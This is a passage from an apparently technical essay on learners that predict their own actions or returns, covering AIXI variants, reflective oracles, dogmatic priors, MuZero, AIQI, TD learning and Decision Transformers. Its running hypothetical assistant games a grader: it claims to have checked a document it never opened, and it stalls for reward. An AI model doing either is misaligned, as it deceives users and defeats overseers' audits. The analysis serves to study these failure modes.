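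They also left open whether joint AIXI would ever run into the problem by itself. Their proof requires an adversary to pick a sequence of actions that no program can compute. The best policy in the copying environment is to output 1 every time, and a universal predictor easily learns an endless string of 1s. But joint AIXI chooses its actions through a planning process that no program can carry out, so those actions may not form a simple pattern.

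Wyeth and Hutter also mention keeping the joint hypotheses but updating their weights on percepts alone. The resulting mixture dominates the predictors of both AIXI and joint AIXI. As with W and S, the problem comes from scoring hypotheses on the learner's actions.

### Putting the learner among its own hypotheses

The assistant in the grader example went wrong because none of its hypotheses matched its own behaviour. Joint AIXI has the same problem. A program can at least approximate each of its hypotheses, but its own policy is harder to compute than any of them, so none of them matches it and joint AIXI lacks a grain of truth.

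Adding the missing policy to the list doesn't solve the problem, because the new entry changes the mixture, which makes a different policy best. The learner needs a list that already contains the policy that is best according to that list, which is another kind of fixed point.

In 2015, Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano found a way to build an ideal learner that predicts its own actions along with the world. They gave programs access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with a probability above one half. A program could try to create a paradox by querying the oracle about itself and doing the opposite, outputting 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids the paradox by answering yes or no at random with equal probability. The program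 then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and neither answer counts as wrong at that threshold.

With such an oracle, an AIXI-like learner can be one of its own hypotheses. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google, extends the construction to learners with a single set of beliefs about themselves and the world. Given a grain of truth, their predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities. Self-reference therefore doesn't prevent accurate prediction, at least on the path the learner actually follows.

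The paper also proposes a second oracle, which answers questions only about the learner's own universal predictor. Unlike the original, it doesn't have to assign an output to programs that never finish. But all learners that use it must share one prior, and none can plan infinitely far ahead. Both oracles are mathematical devices, and neither provides a method for giving a real system a grain of truth.

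These embedded learners still treat their actions as evidence. The paper describes them as acting as if their choices decide which universe they live in. At each step, the learner rules out universes in which it would have acted differently, and it picks the action that leaves the most rewarding ones. This was wishful thinking in the grader example, but here percepts keep eliminating universes too. If the learner has a grain of truth, its forecasts for the path it takes must eventually match what happens, so it can't keep expecting a lenient grader while bad scores come in.

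A learner's action is sometimes real evidence about what others will do. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, a learner plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the learner thinks its opponent will make the same choice with probability $p$, it expects $2p$ from cooperating and $p + 3(1-p)$ from defecting, so cooperating is better whenever $p$ is above 0.75. Against an exact copy, $p$ is 1, so two learners that reason this way both cooperate and get 2 each. Learners that treat their choice as independent of the opponent's both defect and get 1 each.

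A learner can also reach cooperation through a false belief. In another example from the paper, two learners without self-models play the game repeatedly, and each gives some weight to the hypothesis that the world copies its moves. If that weight is high enough, both cooperate and are better off for it. Each then sees the other's move match its own in every round. Neither player causes the other's move, but nothing they observe contradicts the hypothesis, so this is a self-fulfilling prophecy in Merton's sense.

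### Self-AIXI and the reluctant swimmer

AIXI plans its future actions but never predicts them, which can be a weakness. Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, gives the example of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, because each time it plans to behave properly. A robot that predicted its own actions could learn that it misbehaves there.

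Self-prediction can also save work. Game-playing programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero search ahead for good moves and train a network to predict what the search will choose. In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an ideal version called Self-AIXI. It has one mixture over environments, $\xi$, and a separate mixture over its own possible policies, $\zeta$. Percepts update the first and actions update the second, so an action is never evidence about the world. Self-AIXI chooses by looking a single step ahead:

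$$\pi_S(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a}\, Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h_{<t},a)$$

The $Q$ term is the return the learner expects if it takes action $a$ now and afterwards behaves as its self-model $\zeta$ predicts. The self-model compensates for this short planning horizon. Each choice improves slightly on the learner's predicted habits, and the self-model learns to predict these improvements. Once it predicts one step of planning in the future, planning one step now amounts to planning two steps ahead, and the horizon keeps growing in this way.

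Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI's expected return converges to the best return possible under its beliefs, which is what AIXI would get. They also ran a small test with practical approximations of both agents. The approximation of Self-AIXI did better in three environments and equally well in the other two.

The proof makes two main assumptions. The first is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers. Catt and colleagues assumed this without giving an example, but reflective oracles can supply one. The second assumption, which they call "sensible off-policy", is harder to justify. The reward forecast by the self-model can fall short of what the best possible play would earn, and the assumption limits how much this shortfall can grow when the learner leaves its usual path. If a reward counts for 90% as much when it comes one step later, the shortfall must grow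 by less than about 11%. They conjectured that the condition would hold except in some exotic cases.

Wyeth describes a simple case where it fails, which came from a researcher known as Diffractor. An agent wants to reach another island. It is an excellent swimmer, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying put is worth 0.5, crossing is worth 1 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent's self-model assigns a probability of only 0.4 to swimming after the jump, the agent values jumping at 0.4 and stays where it is. If it had jumped, it would have chosen to swim, because crossing is worth more than drowning. Because it never jumps, it never gets the evidence that would correct its self-model.

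AIXI would plan both the jump and the swim, so it would cross if it knew the same facts about the water. Self-AIXI stays on the island because it makes a mistaken prediction about itself. Wyeth points out that planning the whole route in advance would solve the swimmer's problem but bring back the robot's, because the agent would again assume that it controls everything it does later.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* later disproved the conjecture. For some choice of the universal machine that sets the prior weights, there is a computable environment in which Self-AIXI never converges to the best response to its own beliefs, even with a grain of truth. The same holds for any learner that plans a fixed number of steps ahead and relies on its self-model after that. The result doesn't cover every prior, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to strange sets of hypotheses.

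Wyeth's proposal, self-reflective AIXI, combines joint beliefs, one-step planning and a reflective oracle. With the oracle, it hardly matters whether a learner has one joint mixture or separate mixtures for itself and the world. Wyeth showed that the two designs assign any history the same probability to within a constant factor, so each can learn what the other assumes. Wyeth also tried to prove that a learner with enough trust in its own future choices acts almost optimally, but has since marked the proof as broken because it mishandles the value of actions the learner doesn't take. Wyeth now doubts that the theorem is true as stated, so this design has no proven solution to the swimmer's difficulty.

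### A fear that the learner never tests

The swimmer doubts itself, but a learner can get stuck in the same way over a belief about the world. Leike and Hutter showed how badly this can go for AIXI. Take any policy $\pi$ that a program can compute, however poor, and imagine an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like AIXI's usual mixture $\xi$ as long as the learner follows $\pi$. If the learner ever departs from $\pi$, the environment gives it a reward of zero forever. Leike and Hutter then built a new mixture that strongly favours this environment:

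$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

They call the result a *dogmatic prior*. While the learner follows $\pi$, the two parts of the mixture make identical predictions, so no percept can shift weight between them, and the frightening part keeps its initial share of $1/(1+\varepsilon)$.

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The share is then about 91%, so the expected reward for departing from $\pi$ is at most about 0.09, even if the ordinary part of the mixture assigns it a perfect reward. AIXI therefore sticks to $\pi$ as long as it expects an average reward above 0.1 from it. If $\pi$ is to write the stock sentence without opening the document, and this brings in 0.2 on average, the learner will keep writing the sentence. It will predict what it receives as well as an ordinary AIXI on the same path would.

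The new mixture still includes every environment in the old one, so the learner has a grain of truth. Leike and Hutter used this to prove that a suitable prior can make AIXI imitate any computable policy, with a return arbitrarily close to that policy's. Changing the universal machine adds only a limited number of errors for pure prediction, but it can change everything a learner does when that learner also acts. The self-confirming equilibria in Ba's work have the same structure.

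A self-model doesn't protect against this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* shows that in general environments, for any fixed set of deterministic policies, some beliefs fit everything the learners observe and make each policy look optimal, whether or not the learners have self-models.

Exploration can help the learner find out that departing from $\pi$ is safe. Under Thompson sampling, for example, the learner draws one hypothesis at random according to the weights and acts on it for a while. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, a draw between the two parts would pick the ordinary one about 9% of the time, which would give the learner a chance to find this out. But some departures are dangerous. Catt and colleagues cite a result that agents with the strongest guarantees of eventually acting optimally in every environment are also certain to die, because an agent that tests every danger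 will eventually test a real one.

### Is self-prediction to blame?

The dogmatic prior traps AIXI even though AIXI has no self-model, so self-prediction can't be the general cause of self-confirming beliefs. Such beliefs confirm themselves because the learner stops trying alternatives. The swimmer example shows that self-prediction does add a new kind of belief that can trap a learner this way. Because Self-AIXI's conjecture failed, this example is the strongest evidence in the theory that self-prediction itself can do harm. The case against joint AIXI is weaker, because its known failure requires an adversary to choose the actions and normalisation removes that failure in deterministic environments.

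The convergence theorems support self-prediction. A learner that has a grain of truth can model its own actions and still predict their results correctly. The assistant in the grader example lacked a grain of truth, and it became more confident that the grader was lenient with every bad score. No practical system has been proven to have a grain of truth.

Even in the favourable theorems, a policy is optimal if it collects the most reward, whether or not it succeeds at the task. A learner could therefore be optimal in this sense by writing the stock sentence.

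## Can a learner do well by predicting only its own return?

AIXI and its relatives predict what the world will do, and some also predict their own actions. They use these predictions to rank actions, which requires only one number per action. A learner could try to predict that number directly.

The number is the expected return. Let $r_t$ be the reward at step $t$, and let the *discount factor* $g$ be the share of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay:

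$$R_t = r_t + g\,r_{t+1} + g^2\,r_{t+2} + \dots$$

If $g$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 now and another 1 at the next step make a return of 1.9. The *value function* $V$ gives the expected return from each situation under a given policy. The *action value* $Q$, which Self-AIXI also uses to choose, is the same quantity with the first action fixed in advance. The values of successive situations must fit together, because the return from here is the next reward plus the discounted return from wherever that step leads:

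$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r + g\,V(s')\,\right]$$

This is the *Bellman equation*, and computing its right-hand side is a *Bellman update*. A learner with accurate action values can pick good actions without knowing why those actions lead to reward. The assistant with the stock sentence could learn that the sentence is worth 0.9 while knowing nothing about documents, users or graders.

### What MuZero keeps and what it discards

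DeepMind's MuZero, introduced in 2019, learns partly by predicting its own return. Its predecessor AlphaZero was given the rules of each game, but MuZero had to learn a substitute for them. It turns the board or screen into a hidden state, which is a list of numbers, and computes a new hidden state for each action it considers (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). From every hidden state it predicts the reward, the value and the move its own search would choose. Training runs the model five steps ahead and corrects those three predictions.

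MuZero's hidden state doesn't have to resemble the board or hold enough information to redraw it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the part of the model that predicts the next hidden state has no training target of its own. MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly beat it at Go, and set a new record across 57 Atari games.

The theory behind this is *value equivalence*, from *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020). Given a set of policies and a set of functions that assign a number to each state, two models are value equivalent if they give the same Bellman update for every policy and function in those sets, even if they differ in everything else.

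For the assistant, "everything else" could include whether its answers are right. If skipping the document made half its answers wrong but the grader still gave every answer 0.9, a model that left out correctness would predict the rewards perfectly. If the set also included a function that equals 1 when an answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the two models would give different updates, and the simplified one would fail the test. Grimm and colleagues proved that the class of equivalent models shrinks as the sets grow, until only the true model remains. A learner that needs to predict only its reward has no such function in its set, so it has no reason to keep track of correctness.

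Even the values MuZero does predict are less reliable than one would expect from its scores. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) links a variant of MuZero's training loss to value equivalence, but only for the policy that gathered the data. For *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 20 or 30 copies of MuZero on each of three simple games and compared the learned models with the real games. Errors were close to zero over short horizons but grew over longer ones, and they were larger for action sequences that MuZero was unlikely to take. MuZero's learned policy normally keeps the search to sequences that the model predicts more accurately. When the researchers removed that policy from the search and replaced the value network with simulated play, planning with the model failed completely in two of the games.

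Another flaw appears if the model is random, which MuZero's originally wasn't. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that MuZero's loss can then teach the wrong values even when the model is perfect. For example, a coin flip might lead to a state worth 1 or a state worth 0. Training samples one state from the model and another from the world, and pulls the value of the first towards the value of the second. Since the two samples are independent, both states end up with a value of 0.5, which is the correct average but wrong for each state.

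### AIQI: predicting the return and nothing else

MuZero still has a model of a sort. In February 2026, Kim and Lee asked whether an ideal learner could act well without one. Their learner, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), is *model-free*, meaning it doesn't model its environment. It is the first such agent proven to behave near-optimally in the very general settings that AIXI was built for.

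AIQI predicts the return over the next $H$ steps, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and rounded down to one of $M$ levels. Call this number $z$. The learner writes past values of $z$ into its history and treats the next one as a missing symbol to predict. The difficulty is that $z$ arrives late. With a horizon of three steps, the return at step 9 depends on the rewards at steps 9, 10 and 11, so nobody can write it down before step 11 is over. AIQI therefore inserts a return only once every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $N = 4$, the history it consults at step 13 ends like this:

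$$\dots\; a_9\, z_9\, e_9\;\; a_{10}\, e_{10}\;\; a_{11}\, e_{11}\;\; a_{12}\, e_{12}\;\; a_{13}$$

The next symbol should be $z_{13}$. At step 14, AIQI switches to a different predictor, which has returns inserted at steps 2, 6 and 10. AIQI keeps $N$ such predictors and uses them in rotation.

Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture. Its hypotheses, the *return-predictors*, give a probability to every possible $z$ after a given history and action, and their weights change only when a return comes in. The learner's own actions never count as data, so the contest between models W and S would stay level here. AIQI then averages over the possible returns to get an estimated action value:

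$$\hat{Q}(h_{<t},a_t) = \sum_{z} z\;\psi(z \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)$$

Here $\psi$ is the current mixture in the rotation. AIQI takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with a small probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

The return after an action depends on what AIQI does next. To predict that return well, AIQI must predict the consequences of its own later behaviour, even though it never explicitly forecasts the behaviour itself. For a grain of truth, its hypotheses must therefore include the true distribution of returns under its own policy. As with the embedded learners, reflective oracles can make this possible in theory.

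Kim and Lee proved that, given a grain of truth, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ there are settings under which AIQI's value eventually stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best any policy could achieve from the same point. For a tolerance of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their conditions allow at most one random action per thousand steps on average, and require at least 1,000 levels of return, a horizon of 66 steps and a period of at least 104.

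With those settings and two possible actions, the proof that AIQI is eventually near-optimal takes effect only once the mixture's probabilities are within about $10^{-129}$ of the truth. A real learner might do well far earlier, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it. The theorem also compares AIQI only with what is achievable from the same point. If a random action has already ruined the learner's prospects, AIQI is near-optimal only relative to the poor options that remain.

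The proof depends on the random actions. Because AIQI occasionally tries every action, its predictions also become accurate for actions it rarely takes, and an untested expectation of a bad outcome, like the one in the dogmatic prior, can't last. Kim and Lee showed that adding the same exploration to Self-AIXI gives it a similar guarantee, without the doubtful assumption in the original proof.

### Learning from someone else's record

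The guarantee covers data that AIQI gathers for itself. It fails when another agent's choices produced the data, and Kim and Lee's counterexample shows why. In a two-step version, each episode consists of two button presses. Pressing button 1 twice earns 1, pressing button 1 and then any other button earns 0, and starting with any other button earns 0.3 regardless of the second press.

The agent that made the record often started with button 1 but pressed it again only 15% of the time. In that record, starting with button 1 yields an average reward of 0.15 and starting with another button yields 0.3, so AIQI avoids button 1. Its estimates are correct, but they depend on what the other agent did after its first press. If an episode had already begun with button 1, AIQI would press the button again and collect the full reward.

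A *self-optimizing* learner learns to act optimally from such a record whenever some policy can. AIXI has this property, but AIQI doesn't. AIXI models what the buttons do separately from the habits of whoever pressed them, so it can combine two presses into a plan that the other agent seldom carried out. A return-predictor combines the buttons' effects and the other agent's habits into one number and can't easily separate them.

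Kim and Lee also built a version of AIQI that runs on a computer, using a standard method for predicting strings of bits. They compared it with a similar approximation of AIXI on a three-card poker game, a 4-by-4 grid, and rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with an exploitable habit. Over eight runs of each, AIQI did better for the same computing time, largely because it does no planning. The AIXI approximation can play optimally with orders of magnitude more computation. These are tiny problems, and the tested program left out the extra gap between $H$ and $N$ that the proof requires, so the experiments support the idea more than the theorem.

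### Does the world model really disappear?

AIQI pursues one reward, but some learners can carry out many different instructions. Richens, Abel and colleagues proved in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that if such a learner reliably achieves a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outsider can reconstruct how its environment works from the learner's choices alone.

The method is to offer the agent either-or goals, such as making a sticky door open either more than 60 times in 100 tries or at most 60 times, and observe which it pursues. With enough of these choices, an observer can reconstruct the probability of the door opening that the agent's behaviour implies. If the true probability is one half and the agent handles goals 101 steps deep with a failure rate of 10% relative to the best possible, the reconstructed probability is off by at most about 0.075. Agents that optimize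 only for the immediate next step need no such model, and their choices can't be used to usefully estimate these probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond the fully observed settings of the original proof and to less general agents.

So training a versatile assistant only on returns won't reliably keep it ignorant of the world. The theorem isn't reassuring either, because an assistant can know how documents work and still choose its answers by their expected score.

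### How a value estimate can confirm itself

AIQI waits for the rewards to arrive before it corrects a forecast, which is slow when the horizon is long. Most practical methods shorten the wait by *bootstrapping*, which means they observe a few rewards and use the learner's own estimate for the rest. The learner is then trained partly to match its own output. *Temporal-difference learning* (TD learning) bootstraps after as little as one step, and MuZero's value targets also end with an estimate from its own search.

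The smallest example is a state that leads back to itself. Say the assistant can reply "still working on it", which earns a reward of 0 and leaves the conversation exactly where it was. The Bellman equation for this state is $V = r + gV$, and with $r = 0$ it becomes

$$(1-g)\,V = 0$$

If $g$ is 0.9, the only solution is $V = 0$, which is correct because stalling never earns anything. If $g$ is 1, the equation reduces to $V = V$ and every number fits. An assistant that starts out believing stalling is worth 10 will find that belief confirmed at every step, so if finishing the task is worth 1, it will stall forever.

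Discount factors just below 1 give the right answer, but they make a wrong answer hard to notice. The mismatch below is the difference between the two sides of the equation when $V$ is 10. Each update replaces $V$ with $gV$.

| Discount factor | Mismatch when $V = 10$ | Updates until $V$ is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 459 |
| 1 | 0 | never |

This problem has affected published methods. In *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024) examined a popular way of rewarding a system for satisfying a logical rule. Several research groups using it had allowed one discount factor to equal 1. In the paper's example, one action leads to success, worth 1, and another leads to a dead end that loops to itself. Any constant value for the dead end satisfies the Bellman equation, so a learner that settles on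 2 prefers the dead end to success. Xuan and colleagues proved that the equation has a single, correct solution if the discount factor is below 1, or if the designer fixes the value of all such dead ends at zero.

Discounting doesn't rule out wrong value functions when the data have gaps. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) showed that with a finite data set, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly. Suppose the assistant's logs show conversations moving from state A to state B with no reward, and all end at B. With a discount factor of 0.9, the equation holds if both states have a value of 0, but also if A has a value of 9 and B has a value of 10. The learner needs data on what happens after B to decide between them.

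A correct value function can still lead to the wrong behaviour. If the grader gave each "still working on it" message 0.5, stalling would be worth $0.5/(1-0.9) = 5$ and finishing the task only 1, so an assistant that predicted its reward signal correctly would stall.

### Byrnes's long-term predictor

In *The "long-term predictor", and TD learning*, a chapter of an online series on brain-like AI last revised in 2024, Steven Byrnes describes a circuit that learns something true even though it usually supplies its own targets. The circuit starts with a component that predicts a signal a fraction of a second ahead. A switch sets the component's learning target, which is usually its own output. Occasionally a fixed circuit overrides that output and supplies the true value.

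Byrnes's example is an ancient worm that must decide when to make digestive enzymes. While it digs through uniform sand, its situation, or *context*, stays the same. The predictor's output is its own target, so the predictor makes no error and learns nothing. This is the self-loop with $g = 1$. The predictor learns only when the fixed circuit overrides it. If the worm is eating without enough enzymes, the circuit increases production. If the worm has been making enzymes for a long time and no food has come, the circuit stops production. The prediction settles where the upward and downward corrections balance.

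Without the order to stop, a worm that wrongly expects food would go on making enzymes with a perfect prediction record. An uneventful step carries no information in Byrnes's switch, so the circuit needs something that treats a long absence of food as evidence. Ordinary TD learning does this automatically, because it records a reward of zero at each uneventful step and, with discounting, each zero lowers the estimate.

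When the context changes, the predictor can also learn between overrides, because its newer output becomes the target for its older one. This helps if the newer output reflects something the worm has just found out, but any error in the newer output also spreads to the older one.

Byrnes believes the brain contains many such circuits, in loops between the striatum and the hypothalamus and brainstem, with dopamine carrying the corrections. This part is conjecture, but the arithmetic of the switch holds whether or not brains use it. Byrnes reports no "smoking-gun proof", corrected much of the anatomy after the first version, and worked out the circuit's behaviour by reasoning, not simulation.

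### How much independent truth is enough?

That arithmetic is short. Let a fraction $p$ of the training targets come from outside, with a true value $T$, while the rest are copies of the learner's current estimate. If each training step closes a fraction $\alpha$ of the gap between estimate and target, the average change in a fixed context is

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,p\,(T - V)$$

The copies don't change the estimate, so it converges to $T$ whenever $p$ is above zero and stays at its starting value when $p$ is zero. As in Hardt's retraining equation, even a small share of outside truth determines where learning ends, and the size of that share affects only the speed.

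Suppose the assistant estimates the value of answers containing the stock sentence at 0.9, and auditors who check whether it opened the document would give them 0.3. They audit one answer in a hundred, and each audit closes a tenth of the remaining gap. After 1,000 answers the estimate has fallen to about 0.51, and after 5,000 it is within 0.01 of the auditors' figure, so auditing 1% of answers is enough to correct the estimate in this example.

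Which answers the auditors check matters more than how many they check. Suppose they check only answers that lack the stock sentence, because those look suspicious, and the assistant keeps separate estimates for answers with and without it. The estimate for answers with the sentence will still be 0.9 after a million answers. The audits must also be independent of what they correct, which is a particular worry for language models trained on their own judgements. Auditors who read the answer but never look at the log will be as impressed by the sentence as the original raters were, so their corrections will keep the estimate at 0.9.

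## Why does a model asked to predict success imagine it instead of achieving it?

Engineers can also turn reward predictions into behaviour without estimating any values. They train a generative model on records of past runs, tell it that the next run will end with a high reward, and carry out the actions it predicts. *Decision Transformer* (2021) helped make this approach popular. In its training records, the reward still to come, or *return-to-go*, appears before each action:

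$$\hat{R}_1,\, s_1,\, a_1,\;\; \hat{R}_2,\, s_2,\, a_2,\; \dots$$

To use the trained model, an engineer writes a high number in the first slot, and the model samples an action from $P(a \mid s, \hat{R} = \text{high})$. After each step, the engineer subtracts the reward received from that number and asks for the remainder. In the paper's illustration, the training data were random walks on a small graph, yet the model pieced together the shortest path to the goal when asked for the highest possible return at each point.

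The graph was a favourable case because each step always led to the same place and the records showed everything that mattered. The model predicts what agents did in runs that ended well, but the engineer wants to know what would make this run end well. If the successful agents were lucky, or knew something the records don't show, copying their actions won't bring the same result. The model will still predict a high reward, because those actions went with high rewards in its records.

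### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* gives a small example of this. One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trains on records of which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not of what the expert knew. When asked to act like the expert, the model opens each box half the time.

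Suppose it opens box 1. If it treats this choice as evidence, it reasons that an expert would certainly open box 1 if the prize were there, and would never do so otherwise:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid \text{open 1}) = \frac{1 \times \frac12}{1 \times \frac12 + 0 \times \frac12} = 1$$

The model now predicts a prize with certainty, and it would have done the same if it had opened box 2, but its real chance of a prize is one half. The prediction would have been right if the expert had opened the box, but the model chose without the expert's information.

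The correct calculation treats the action as an intervention, written $do(\text{open 1})$. Let $q$ be the probability that the model opens box 1. Since the model doesn't know where the prize is, $q$ is the same in both cases and cancels out:

$$P(\text{prize in 1} \mid do(\text{open 1})) = \frac{q \times \frac12}{q \times \frac12 + q \times \frac12} = \frac12$$

The model can still learn from what it finds, since a frog in box 1 means the prize is in box 2. But it would be a mistake to infer where the prize is from which box it picked. Joint AIXI makes the same mistake when it updates on its own actions.

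The same thing happens with the assistant's stock sentence, "I checked this against the original document." If most people who wrote that had checked, the sentence is good evidence of checking when a person writes it. When a language model samples the sentence and then conditions on it as if a person had written it, the model continues the answer as someone who had read the document would, with confident details. If its training text included ratings, it will also predict a good rating.

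*Shaking the foundations* also shows how this mistake can build up over twenty rounds. In its task, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the other four pay out 25% of the time. The expert knows which machine is best but picks it only 60% of the time, and picks each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose a model imitating this expert pulls machine 3. If the model treats its own pull as evidence of which machine is best, the odds that machine 3 is the best, rather than any given rival, rise by a factor of 6. If the machine then pays nothing, those odds fall by a factor of only 3, so they end up twice as high as before the pull.

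In two of the three runs shown, the model settled on a bad machine, and in the third it found the best one. In one of the two bad runs, it pulled a bad machine 19 times out of 20 and won only five times. When the model treated its pulls as interventions, it ended up mostly pulling the best machine in all three runs. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the pattern follows from the arithmetic.

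The paper's remedy is "counterfactual teaching". The model acts, and then an expert who can see the hidden facts shows what they would have done at that point. Training scores the model on the probability it gave to the expert's action, not to its own. An expert must be available throughout training. The paper leaves open how to do the same with recorded demonstrations, since a recording can't show what would have happened after a different action. More recordings don't help, because the hidden facts influenced all of them. The problem is small when the model can observe nearly everything the expert knew.

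### A model that expects to play badly

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* calls the mistake with the boxes an *auto-suggestive delusion*, in which the model infers a hidden fact from an action it generated without access to that fact. The paper measures the delusion by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. For the two boxes, the divergence between the expert's choices and the model's uninformed ones is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69.

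The paper also introduces *predictor-policy incoherence*, in which a model chooses as if a less competent agent will make its later moves. In its example, a player lays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, and any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time. Everything else loses. A model trains on games by random players, and an engineer then asks it to win. Only a quarter of the random players who start with a diamond go on to lay two more, so diamonds are rare among winning first cards:

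$$P(\text{diamond first} \mid \text{win}) = \frac{\frac12 \times \frac14}{\frac12 \times \frac14 + \frac12 \times \frac12} = \frac13$$

The model therefore starts with a heart two thirds of the time. When it starts with a diamond, it always wins, because every random player who won from there laid two more diamonds. Like the reluctant swimmer, it usually avoids a good first move because it wrongly predicts what would follow. It wins two thirds of its games, which is more than the random players' three eighths, but it could win them all. A bigger model or more games by random players wouldn't change this, because one third of the random players who won did start with a diamond.

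Retraining the model on its own winning games does change it. After one round, the chance of starting with a diamond rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, with the odds doubling each time. The paper defines incoherence as the total difference between how a policy $\pi$ behaves when conditioned on winning and how it behaves otherwise:

$$\kappa(\pi) = \sum_{s} D_{KL}\big(\pi(a \mid s, \text{win})\,\|\,\pi(a \mid s)\big)$$

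It proves that repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy and reduces the incoherence to zero. The theorem covers finite tasks of fixed length with a yes-or-no reward at the end, and the starting policy must give every action a nonzero probability. Retraining on real outcomes also removes the delusion, because the new records include boxes that the model opened without inside information, half of which contained frogs.

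As with the ideal learners, "optimal" refers only to the reward signal. Suppose the grader passes 90% of answers with the stock sentence and 50% of answers without it. Each round of retraining on passed answers multiplies by 1.8 the odds that an answer includes the sentence, so even odds become about 110 to 1 after eight rounds. Retraining stops the assistant from imagining rewards it won't get, but also makes it better at reproducing the reward.

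In one of the paper's experiments with small transformers, the model had to open a padlock by flipping 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were always the same, and the other five changed from game to game. The training games came from experts who knew the whole code, so the model learned to expect success after a few flips, even though it couldn't know the five that changed. Retraining on its own attempts made the model much better at forecasting its failures, cutting the delusion measure from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate rose only from 16.3% to 17.1%. A model trained without any expert games succeeded only 0.05% of the time.

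The other experiment used tic-tac-toe against an opponent who moved at random, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth 0.5. A model trained on all 255,168 possible games averaged 0.57 when it moved first, and 0.71 when asked to win. Two rounds of retraining on its own games raised its average when asked to win to 0.83. Measured incoherence fell from 4.5 to 4.0, then rose to 4.6. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a decline only in the long run, but the experiment shows only that play improved, not that incoherence disappeared.

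### Language models that copy their own mistakes

Later work found a related problem in full-sized language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common five-letter words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly, so a wrong earlier total didn't count against it.

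The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did at turn 100. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a clean history, but they also got worse after a faulty one. The frog-box model was overconfident because it treated its own action as evidence of an expert's knowledge, whereas these models seem to treat earlier errors as evidence that the text comes from someone who makes errors.

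Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models try to succeed at the task instead of continuing the text. They also noticed that the models never referred back to earlier answers while reasoning. Deleting old turns helped the other models too, so part of the reasoning models' stability may come from ignoring the history.

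### Asking for luck

Return-conditioning can also go wrong when nobody had inside information. Suppose the records contain two actions. One always pays 2, and the other buys a lottery ticket that pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing, an average of 1. If an engineer asks for a return of 10, the model will always buy a ticket, because every run that earned 10 involved one. Given a return of 10, the model assigns a probability of 1 to the ticket winning, although the real probability is 0.1. Retraining on successful runs doesn't help if success means getting 10, since only the ticket can pay that much.

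Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, described this failure in Decision Transformers and similar methods. Their fix, ESPER, groups runs by what the agent did, not by how chance turned out, and labels each run with its group's average return. To keep luck out of the groups, a second network is trained to predict the environment's next response from a run's group, and groupings that improve its predictions are penalised. In the lottery example, every ticket run would be labelled 1, whether it won or lost, so a request for the highest label would lead to the sure payment of 2. In tests that included Connect Four and the number puzzle 2048, ESPER achieved returns closer to those requested than ordinary return-conditioning did.

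*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) studies methods that run a model, label each run with the result it reached, retrain on the labelled runs, and repeat. A Decision Transformer is essentially one round of this. The paper proves that the repeated process finds optimal behaviour in deterministic worlds and, under some conditions, near-optimal behaviour in worlds that are close to deterministic. It also gives an example of a world with more chance, where the success rate seems to jump after a tiny change in the odds. The results assume a finite world and ignore errors from limited data.

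This helps explain why these methods did well on benchmarks such as simulated robots, where chance plays a small part. It is less reassuring for an assistant that talks to people, because the same answer can get very different replies.

### Preferences written as predictions

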